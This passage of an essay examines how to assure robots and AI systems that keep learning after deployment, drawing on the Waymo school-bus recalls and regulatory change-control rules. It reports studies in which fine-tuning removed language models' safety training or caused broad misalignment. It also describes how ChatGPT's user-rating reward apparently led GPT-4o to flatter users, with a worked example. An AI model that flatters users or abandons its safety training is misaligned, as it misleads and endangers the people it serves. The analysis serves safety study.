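Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials than these calculations require. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the phone-packing policy that 96 robots had helped train succeeded in 118 of 120 trials. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate is between about 0.5% and 5.9%. At 1,000 tasks a day, that would mean about 5 to 59 failures. Even if all 120 trials had succeeded, the upper bound would have been 2.5%.

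The interval also covers only chance variation between trials. All 120 trials took place on two robots, so they provide little evidence of how much the failure rate would vary across a hundred machines.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study by the Toyota Research Institute, compared robot policies in 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The researchers took unusual care to make the tests fair. The people running the physical trials didn't know which policy they were testing, and the order was random. Before each trial, they matched the scene to a reference image laid over the camera view, so that every policy started with the objects in nearly the same places.

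Even so, the team ran only 50 physical trials of each policy per task and condition. A policy that succeeds in 25 of 50 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 37% to 63%. The team detected many of the differences only because it ran more trials than is usual in robotics, and it warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

Human judgment is another source of error. A separate group rechecked about 27% of the team's physical trials and disagreed with the original success mark 2.3% of the time. That much disagreement matters little when comparing policies that succeed about half the time. But in a test of 30,000 attempts, it would mean about 700 disputed outcomes, while a policy that just met the one-in-10,000 claim would have only three real failures. Automatic checks could help with simple outcomes, such as a missing item, if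 they make far fewer mistakes than people.

The Toyota team also explains why good results for one version don't automatically apply to the next. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce policies with different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The success rate to expect from training on a given dataset is

P(success | data) = ∫ P(success | w) × p(w | data) dw,

where w stands for the weights. The first factor is the success rate of a policy with those weights, and the second is how likely training is to produce them. Testing version 7 measures the first factor for a single set of weights. To learn how good version 8 is likely to be, a developer would have to train and test many policies on the same data, and even that assumes that the data stays the same. The team didn't do this because it would have been very expensive.

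After finishing its tests, the team discovered that a coding error had put some of the pretraining data on the wrong scale. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation. The correctly trained model did about as well as the original under normal conditions and better under unfamiliar ones. A company that updates its robots every week is unlikely to run a full set of tests each time if a careful research group can't afford to repeat its tests once.

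### Forgetting and other regressions

Training a neural network on new tasks often makes it worse at old ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives it as the reason today's large language models mostly stay fixed after release.

Further training can even make a robot worse at the task it is being trained on. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, a robot had to turn a cup upside down. After fine-tuning on that task, the model succeeded in 33.5% of trials, well below its success rate before fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position.

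When the researchers changed the lighting, colors and camera positions, the robot no longer froze. But the fine-tuned policy for stacking plates now did worse than one trained from scratch on the same task, though it had not under normal conditions. Testing under only one set of conditions would have missed one of the two problems.

A higher average can also hide a decline on one task. When Wang and colleagues trained a shared policy partly on human corrections, its average score across eight tasks rose. Its score for packing shoes rose from 0.70 to 0.90, while its score for making tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60, a drop that may be due to chance.

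Their own method didn't lower the score on any of the eight tasks while the fleet was learning. About half of each training batch came from older data, which probably helped. Forgetting can therefore be avoided, at least over four hours and on tasks that the training data still covers. It would be harder to avoid in a warehouse arm that learns for a year, especially if its developer discards old recordings.

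The published regressions are mostly large because small ones are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has doubled the failure rate on one task from 1% to 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 trials of each version. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% on the same task, it needs about 23,500, or almost 400 robot-hours per version at 60 trials an hour. Experiments have shown that further training can cause regressions, but tests of 50 or 120 trials cannot show how often it causes small ones in a policy that rarely fails.

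### Different policies at each site, or the same fault everywhere

Tuning a policy separately for each customer multiplies the testing required. A company with 50 warehouses would need 1.5 million attempts without a failure after every round of updates to show that each site's policy fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. It couldn't pool the sites' results, because one warehouse might have a bad policy even if the average failure rate were low.

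Littlewood and Strigini warned that even identical software can be much less reliable at one site than at another, because people use it differently. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. Local training makes that prediction harder because the software also differs between sites.

Some evidence suggests that robots adapt too closely to the place where they learn. *SOP* (2026), which describes AgiBot's system for training robots while they work, compares fleets of one, two and four robots that trained for up to three hours. Larger fleets did better, and the researchers suggest that more varied data kept the policy from fitting the quirks of a single station. But the improvement could also have come from having more data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* provides stronger evidence, because its stool-assembly policy almost stopped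 working on other robots after training on corrections from just one robot.

A shared policy avoids this extra testing, but a bad update can spread quickly. In Wang and colleagues' system, 99% of new policies reached a robot within 55 seconds. Suppose an update raises the failure rate of a hundred packing arms from 0.1% to 1%. If each arm makes 60 attempts an hour, failures across the fleet rise from six an hour to 60. Each arm fails only about once every 100 minutes, so the staff beside it may not notice a problem for hours. Someone monitoring the whole fleet's failure rate would notice much sooner.

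Having many robots also gives less protection than it seems to. If one robot's motor wears out, the others usually keep working, but robots running the same policy tend to fail in the same situations. Littlewood and Strigini describe a milder form of this problem in programs that separate teams wrote for the same job. These programs often fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.

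An ordinary software fault can lead to a bad update without anyone noticing. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, remote servers compute the robots' movements. If the program controlling a robot crashes and restarts, a movement computed before the crash may arrive after the robot's surroundings have changed. The robot could carry out the outdated movement, or the record could pair it with the wrong camera images. The policy would then train on the bad record without any error message appearing. The developers prevent this by labeling each movement with the process that requested it and discarding any that the current process didn't request.

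Someone could also deliberately corrupt the training data. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports an update that caused damage across a fleet, so the concern about these robots is based on how quickly their systems distribute updates.

### Changes that a version number doesn't show

A safety case that requires new tests whenever the weights change can still miss important changes in behavior. Generalist's GEN-1.5 model can sometimes do a new task after an operator places one demonstration in its memory, with no further training. Suppose a night-shift worker records a quick demonstration of moving boxes across the next bench, where a colleague usually stands during the day. The robot arm might copy the movement the next morning, even though its weights have not changed since the company tested it.

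The danger to coworkers is an inference from what the model can do, not a measured result.

The failure rate can also change when the policy and its memory stay the same. Suppose the arm fails on 0.01% of boxes and 1% of glass bottles. If one item in a hundred is a bottle and the rest are boxes, it fails on about 0.02% of all items. If the warehouse signs a drinks company and one item in ten becomes a bottle, the rate rises to about 0.11%, more than five times as high. This can happen with a frozen robot too, but learning in use makes it more likely, because a customer who sees the robot improving will probably trust it with more difficult goods.

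### Further training and safety behavior

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* argues that continual learning could make a safe model unsafe if a malicious user feeds it bad data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. The paper presents this only as a possibility, but experiments on language models support it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's safety training, though less severely. This second result matters more for deployment data because it can happen without an attacker.

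In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect didn't appear when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class. A small difference in what the data implies can therefore have broad effects that a test of coding ability wouldn't detect.

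These models produce text, so the results don't show that a packing arm would become dangerous. An arm's safety depends more on physical behavior, such as slowing down near a person's hand, which it may have learned from demonstrations. Training that rewards speed could weaken that behavior, and the scoring rule of Wang and colleagues rewards speed. It also counts an attempt that narrowly misses a coworker as a full success.

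Wang and colleagues measured success and speed, but not how hard the arms struck objects or how close they came to people. A developer could check for this kind of drift by recording contact forces and distances from people for every version and comparing them with the success rate.

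## The case that a changing system can still be assured

A packing arm can receive a new policy every week and still be unable to move faster than its safety controller allows. If the controller is separate from the policy and stays the same, engineers don't need to retest it after each policy update. Defenders of learning during deployment can therefore argue that the most serious claims in a factory's safety case, such as that the arm won't hit anyone hard enough to injure them, needn't depend on the policy at all. They can make this argument while accepting that nobody can measure very low failure rates for a policy that keeps changing.

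### Safeguards outside the policy

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition took in an earlier specification for robots that share space with people. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists the three kinds of collaboration it covers:

- *Hand-guided control*: a person steers the arm directly by hand.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it.
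- *Power and force limiting*: the robot may touch a person, but limits on its speed and force keep the contact from causing injury.

With separation monitoring, a laser scanner might measure the distance to the nearest person. The safety controller compares this with the distance that the person and the arm could cover before the arm comes to rest. In simplified form, the distance needed is

d = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_a × t_r + b + m,

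where v_p is the person's speed, v_a is the arm's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the arm takes to brake, b is its braking distance and m is a margin for sensor error. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 meters a second, the arm moves at 1 meter a second, and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4. With a braking distance of 0.2 meters and a margin of 0.2, the arm has to start stopping when the person is 1.3 meters away. If the arm moves twice as fast and brakes equally hard, the distance grows to about 2.6 meters. Nothing in the formula depends on what the policy has learned. If version 8 commands a faster movement than version 7 did, the controller simply stops the arm earlier.

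Force limiting needs more care because it allows contact. A hand trapped between the arm and the bench can't move away, so engineers have to assess trapping separately from a brief bump. The standard also sorts robots into two classes. According to IDEC, which sells safety equipment, Class I robots have lower force and speed, while Class II includes most industrial robots and has stricter requirements.

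A fixed safeguard also makes the testing problem from the previous section easier. If the claim about serious injuries depends on the controller, the three million injury-free hours needed to support that claim can come from many versions of the policy.

The policy still affects how often the safeguard has to work. Suppose people and the arm come close enough to require a stop 20 times a day, and the safeguard fails once in 100,000 stops. It will fail about once every 5,000 days. If a new policy reaches toward the next bench more often and triples the number of stops, the interval falls to about 1,700 days, though the safeguard is just as reliable. A company should therefore count safety stops for each version of the policy.

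*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives a general rule for such designs. An update that keeps the agreed interface between components may need only a local check, while moving the boundary between them may invalidate several assurance claims at once. Retraining the packing policy would usually leave the interface unchanged, but letting the policy choose its own speed limit would move the boundary.

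### Drops, defects and falls

The arm can obey every limit on speed and force and still drop a heavy bottle on someone's foot. Stopping the arm can cause the drop if a suction gripper loses its vacuum when the power goes off. Engineers can choose a gripper that holds on without power and keep people out from under the load. But the policy determines how the arm grips each item, so engineers still have to test each version of the policy to support the claim that the arm rarely drops heavy items.

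Quality faults also get past these safeguards. A robot that puts the wrong medicine in a box or leaves a nut loose on a car may hurt someone far from the factory. A separate check, such as scanning a barcode or measuring how tight the nut is, can catch many of these faults, but it has to cover the mistakes a new policy might make, which are hard to list in advance.

Humanoids pose a more basic problem. An arm bolted to the floor usually stays where it is when its power is cut, but a robot balancing on two legs falls over. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a normal stop to end with the power to the motors off. It allows the power to stay on where the work requires it, provided the machine monitors that it stays stopped. It also requires that machines be stable and that a power failure not create a hazard. A humanoid might meet these rules by kneeling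 before it switches off, but that doesn't help if the power fails suddenly. If the robot relies on learned software to keep its balance, that software becomes part of the safety case, and an update to it can't be treated as a change to the packing policy alone.

Even for a fixed arm, new goods can undermine the original assessment. IDEC notes that the 2025 standard defines a robot application to include the items handled and the task program, and that only a complete application can count as collaborative. In Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an interviewee says that the 2011 edition only implied this. An arm that is safe with cardboard boxes may be dangerous with kitchen knives. If a policy learns to handle knives, the application has changed even if nobody has modified the controller.

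Fixed safeguards therefore work best for a stationary arm that handles a limited range of goods. That describes much of the factory work robots do now, but it becomes less true as companies try to use learning to make robots more general.

### Approving changes in advance

The claims that depend on the policy still need evidence after each update, and a change control plan specifies that evidence in advance. The most developed rules come from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve or clear many devices before sale. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for later updates in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change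 control plan*).

The FDA doesn't regulate packing arms, but a similar plan for one might work like this:

1. The developer describes the changes. It will retrain the policy once a month on new records of boxes, bottles and bags, without altering the network, the gripper or the safety controller. Every site will get the same version.
2. It sets out the method, including which records it may use, how it keeps test items out of the training data, and which results a new version must achieve. For example, the new version must do no worse than the old one on a fixed set of difficult items.
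3. It assesses what could go wrong. Training on faster runs might make the arm rougher with glass, so the tests must measure contact force as well as success.
4. The regulator reviews the plan together with the original product.
5. Each month, the developer follows the plan and keeps the results. It releases a version that passes without applying again, and holds back a version that fails.
6. A change outside the plan, such as a new gripper, goes through the ordinary rules for changes and may need a new application.

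*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers labeling, quality systems, and when a change still requires a new submission. This gives the regulator something definite to review. A plan that promised only to "keep improving the policy with customer data" would not do so, because almost any change would fit it.

The plan doesn't shorten the tests. In about two days, ten arms in a test hall could make the 30,000 attempts needed for the claim about heavy items, so a monthly release is realistic. Wang and colleagues' system typically delivers a new policy to a robot within a minute, which leaves no time for such a test. A developer could let the learner change the policy continuously in the background and release one tested version a month, but that would lose much of the speed that online learning is meant to provide.

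### European rules for machines that evolve

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification to a high-risk AI system normally requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded in the technical documentation.

This exception no longer applies to factory robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly, and Article 43(4) isn't one of them. Without this change, according to the law firm Cooley, manufacturers could have had to comply with two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The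 Omnibus also postponed several dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing a directive from 2006 |
| December 2, 2027 | The AI Act's main duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | The AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products (originally August 2027), and new AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |

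Under the Machinery Regulation's own definition, a change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Planned monthly retraining is therefore not a substantial modification. Neither is an unplanned update that makes a robot arm drop more boxes, as long as the existing fence still protects people.

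This is looser than Article 43(4) because the definition doesn't require anyone to have assessed the plan at the start. But the manufacturer's risk assessment before sale must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. A customer who makes a substantial modification, for example by fine-tuning a policy in a way that calls for new protective devices, takes on the manufacturer's duties.

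The Regulation adds stricter requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. These requirements would presumably rule out the demonstration in the previous section, in which a night-shift worker shows an arm how to move boxes across a colleague's bench.

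The machine must also be able to record safety-related decisions by its safety software and log the versions of that software. The decision records must be kept for one year and the version log for five. Authorities can request both to check that the machine complies, but the public can't, so the records won't make up for the lack of published evidence about how robots change.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an independent body must assess self-evolving software that performs a safety function. This applies to a camera system that learns to recognize people and stops a robot arm when it detects one, but not to an ordinary packing policy, which doesn't perform a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to avoid using learning systems in their safeguards.

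The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A policy that changes on the robot during a shift seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a policy qualifies if engineers retrain it in a data center and install a new version every month.

### Tying claims to live measurements

Approving changes in advance works only if the developer can foresee how the robot and its workplace will change. A *dynamic safety case* is meant to catch changes the developer didn't foresee, by linking safety claims to measurements taken while the robot is operating. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold. If the indicator crosses that threshold, the claim no longer holds.

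For the packing arm, the connections might look like this:

| Claim | Live measurement | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| The arm rarely drops heavy items | Drops of heavy items, by policy version | Three drops in 10,000 attempts |
| The policy keeps away from people | Safety stops per shift | Twice the usual number |
| The goods resemble those in the tests | Share of items that the model finds unfamiliar | More than 2% in a day |
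| A separate controller caps the arm's speed | Regular checks of the controller | Any failed check or change to the controller |

The drops are a *lagging* indicator because they are recorded only after a failure, while the share of unfamiliar items is a *leading* indicator that can signal a problem before anything is dropped.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such measurements into a running level of confidence. They start with r observations that support a claim and s that count against it, and calculate

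belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Herd and Heinemann give the example of software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. If the software then missed ten cones in a row, adding them to the count would lower the belief only to 0.952, so a long good record would hide a sudden fault. They therefore let confidence rise gradually while an indicator stays within its limit, but move belief straight to disbelief when the indicator crosses that limit.

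The result can serve as a warning, but it doesn't estimate how likely an accident is. Herd and Heinemann also did their testing in a simulator, where the position of every cone is available, whereas a real car has no data on a cone it failed to detect. A packing station has an advantage here because a barcode scanner or scale can reveal some mistakes within seconds, though neither would detect that the arm had passed close to someone's face.

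Average failure rates can also hide a change in the work. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure rates separately for different situations. A warehouse that knew its arm's failure rates for boxes and bottles could calculate how a new drinks customer would affect the overall rate before the first delivery arrived, but it couldn't do this for goods the arm had never handled. The alarms can also become unreliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that a change in conditions may invalidate the data used to set an alarm's threshold, even if the system is still operating safely.

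Carmakers are moving from voluntary standards like UL 4600 toward binding rules. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems don't pose an unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance after release (UN News, 2026). The companion technical regulation combines a safety case with virtual, track and road tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

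UL 4600 shows a company how to connect a measurement to a claim, while the UN rules also give authorities a role in checking the company's work. Neither makes it easy to decide how large an update must be before the old approval stops applying. In May 2026, a UN list of further work still included "system updates and thresholds" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

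*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software. It also says that reusing results from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine learning, because nobody can explain how the models work. Engineers can still carry over some of the evidence in several ways, but each adds an assumption.

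A developer can first test a new version without letting it control the robot. Version 8 receives the live camera images and proposes movements while version 7 operates the arm. This works well for judgments that someone can check later, such as whether an object is a bottle, but less well for movements. If version 8 proposes gripping the bottle higher than version 7 does, nobody finds out whether the bottle would have slipped. The method assumes that letting version 8 act wouldn't have changed what happened next, which is often wrong for a robot because each movement affects the next camera image.

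With *staged release*, the developer gives version 8 control of a few robots first. Suppose version 8 fails in 1% of attempts, ten times as often as version 7, and the company installs it on five of its hundred arms. In two hours, the five arms make 600 attempts. On average, version 8 would fail six times and version 7 would fail 0.6 times. If the company withdraws any version that fails three or more times, it has about a 94% chance of catching version 8 and only about a 2% chance of wrongly withdrawing a version as good as version 7. Installing version 8 on all hundred arms at once would have caused about 120 failures in the same two hours.

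This assumes that the five stations resemble the others and that failures are visible quickly. It wouldn't catch crushed corners that customers report a week later, or injuries so rare that they would almost never happen in a few hours of work.

*Rollback*, returning to the previous version, limits the damage when a release goes wrong, though it can't undo an injury. It works only if the old version still suits the job. If the warehouse has switched to stickier cardboard since version 7 was current, going back could make things worse. The company must also remove any new demonstrations from the robot's memory, since restoring the old weights wouldn't delete them.

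Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give staged release a mathematical basis. The idea is to start with limited operation, where the total risk is small, and to expand as the record of safe operation grows. A simple version of the calculation starts with engineers who are confident, with probability θ, that a system will never cause a certain accident under its present conditions. They assume nothing about how often it fails if they are wrong. After n attempts without an accident, the chance of getting through another kn attempts is at least the smallest value of

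[θ + (1 − θ) × x^(1+k)] / [θ + (1 − θ) × x],

where x can be anything from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance that an unsafe system would have survived the first n attempts. If θ is 0.9 and the next stage is as long as the record so far, the result is 97.4%. Without that prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 50%. If the next stage is only a tenth as long, the result is 99.6%. A company can therefore keep each stage short enough to hold the risk below a chosen limit.

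This argument depends on having a good reason for the 90%. Engineers might have one for a simple speed controller that they have inspected and tested thoroughly. It is much harder to believe that a learned policy will never drop a bottle. The argument therefore supports fixed safeguards better than it supports the policy.

Conservative Bayesian methods can also use evidence from before a change. They combine test results with a few stated beliefs to find the lowest confidence consistent with both. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this approach to software that replaces an older version believed to be worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to records that include rare failures.

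Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through the case of a self-driving car that has no recorded failures in winter and now has to drive in summer. They want to show that the car fails in no more than one in 1,000 driving scenarios. They start out 80% confident that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season. They are also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of scenarios in summer and 14% in winter.

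After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car meets the target is 84.4%, not counting the winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 old scenarios replace only about 120 new ones, and more winter driving adds less and less. The old record helps, but far less than a company advertising millions of past picks might hope.

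The software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. To apply the method to a packing arm, a developer would need evidence that version 8 is no worse than version 7. Weather records can help show that summer is easier than winter, but there is no equally simple way to compare a system before and after retraining. The assumption that a new version is no worse can fail badly, as it did with the stool-assembly policy that nearly stopped working on other robots. Trials on several robots would have exposed that regression quickly, so old evidence is most useful alongside new tests for large regressions.

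### What companies must report after accidents

These methods all depend on failures being reported, and the rules for cars do more to ensure this than the rules for factory robots. The UN regulation makes reporting a continuing duty for carmakers. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The agency asks for the system's version, which helps investigators check whether an update made crashes more common, although companies can ask to keep it confidential.

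In the United States, the employer has the main duty to report injuries involving factory robots. It must report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. The same rule applies whether or not a robot was involved, and it doesn't require the employer to say which policy the robot was running.

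In the EU, manufacturers must alert authorities if they find that a machine presents a risk. Under the Machinery Regulation, national governments also collect data on accidents and serious close calls for certain categories of machinery, but they send it to the Commission only every five years. A policy updated weekly would change about 260 times between reports.

By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on serious incidents, under which providers normally report within 15 days. They cover only high-risk AI, and AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. The requirements therefore probably won't cover a packing arm with a learned policy and ordinary fixed safeguards. If the arm drops a heavy box that narrowly misses someone's foot, the developer may never hear about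 it unless its contract with the warehouse requires staff to report near misses.

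## The record of systems updated from data gathered in use

Factories publish almost nothing about updates that made their robots worse. The best public records cover robotaxis, whose makers must report safety defects to a regulator, and software with so many users that faults quickly become news. Critics of updating systems from data gathered in use expect tests before release to miss serious faults. Defenders expect monitoring to find those faults early enough for the developer to undo them, so both could be right about the same update.

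The cases below involve Waymo's robotaxis, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Cursor's coding models. OpenAI and Cursor trained directly on how users reacted. Waymo hasn't said which data went into the release that caused its problem, so its case mostly concerns how well a company can repair a fleet already in service. Most of these faults became public because something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often updates fail.

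### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Every US state prohibits passing a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem of cars moving while waiting for a school bus to the combination of an old feature and a new software release. The old feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software then sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the bus's way and moved it. The old feature had never caused this before, and engineers could have tested each part separately and found nothing wrong.

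Waymo gives these dates for 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the new release |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drives on (the first known case) |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
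| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first case, and no car hit anyone because of the fault. Staged release slows the spread of a bad update, but it also slows repairs, and eight weeks passed between the first case and the last installation of the fix.

Other people found the problem separately. Video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on October 17. The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its buses. A district police official says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a Waymo car, so the district might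 not have known about the problem without the cameras.

By November 20, the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Austin ISD (2025) complained in a letter to Waymo that five of them came after November 5, when the company had written that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. In one case, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. These five violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but they don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17.

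The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Four days after the letter, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had paused service, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one about three weeks after it finished updating the cars. When a company can update its whole fleet remotely, a recall may do more to inform the public than to get the cars fixed.

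### What happened after the fix

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours. The company has said it was collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. Waymo set up this session to collect data because its cars had failed in service.

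Engineers can learn from such a session what a bus's lights look like from many angles, but not whether a fault has become rare. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, there would have been 240 approaches. Even if all of them had gone well, the failure rate could still have been more than 1%. The approaches would also have taken place in a parking lot, without impatient drivers.

The violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists new ones on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the total to 24. Waymo told the station that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The district's numbers are consistent with that, since violations had averaged 1.5 a week up to the November letter and the next five occurred over about eight weeks. But schools were closed for part of that time,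 and with so few events the drop could be chance. Measuring the improvement would require Waymo to publish how many stopped buses its cars encountered before and after the update.

The district also compared the cars with human drivers. It had issued more than 7,000 citations that school year, and about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester didn't receive a second. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, since its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks would predict. Even if that is right, the cars could have a good average record across all driving and still handle one situation badly.

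The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, examined the January 12 violation. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

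Changing how the software treats priority vehicles wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the wrong answer came from a person. If a developer that trains on interventions stored that answer as a correct label, the next version of the software would learn that a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms has no active signals. Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that Waymo trained on it. But a robot company whose remote staff clear hundreds of stuck packing arms a day will also record some wrong answers, so it should check a sample of the answers before training on them.

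Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that another Waymo vehicle passed a loading school bus in Austin on March 25 and that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. The rate of violations could still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the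 total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The fix didn't eliminate the behavior, and NHTSA hasn't yet decided whether it was inadequate.

Waymo has since filed more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that two of them cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One is for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other is for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second problem sounds similar to the school-bus problem, although the causes may differ.

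### How user ratings made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI used deployment data more directly. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT, and the update began agreeing with almost anything, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

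OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by fine-tuning them on examples of good answers, then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, so the data can be useful. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

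Giving more weight to user ratings can make training favor flattery over honesty, even if neither the ratings nor the main signal changes. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the main score plus w times the user score. With w = 0.3, the honest answer gets 0.95 and the flattering one 0.87. With w = 0.6, the honest answer gets 1.10 and the flattering one 1.14, so training now favors flattery.

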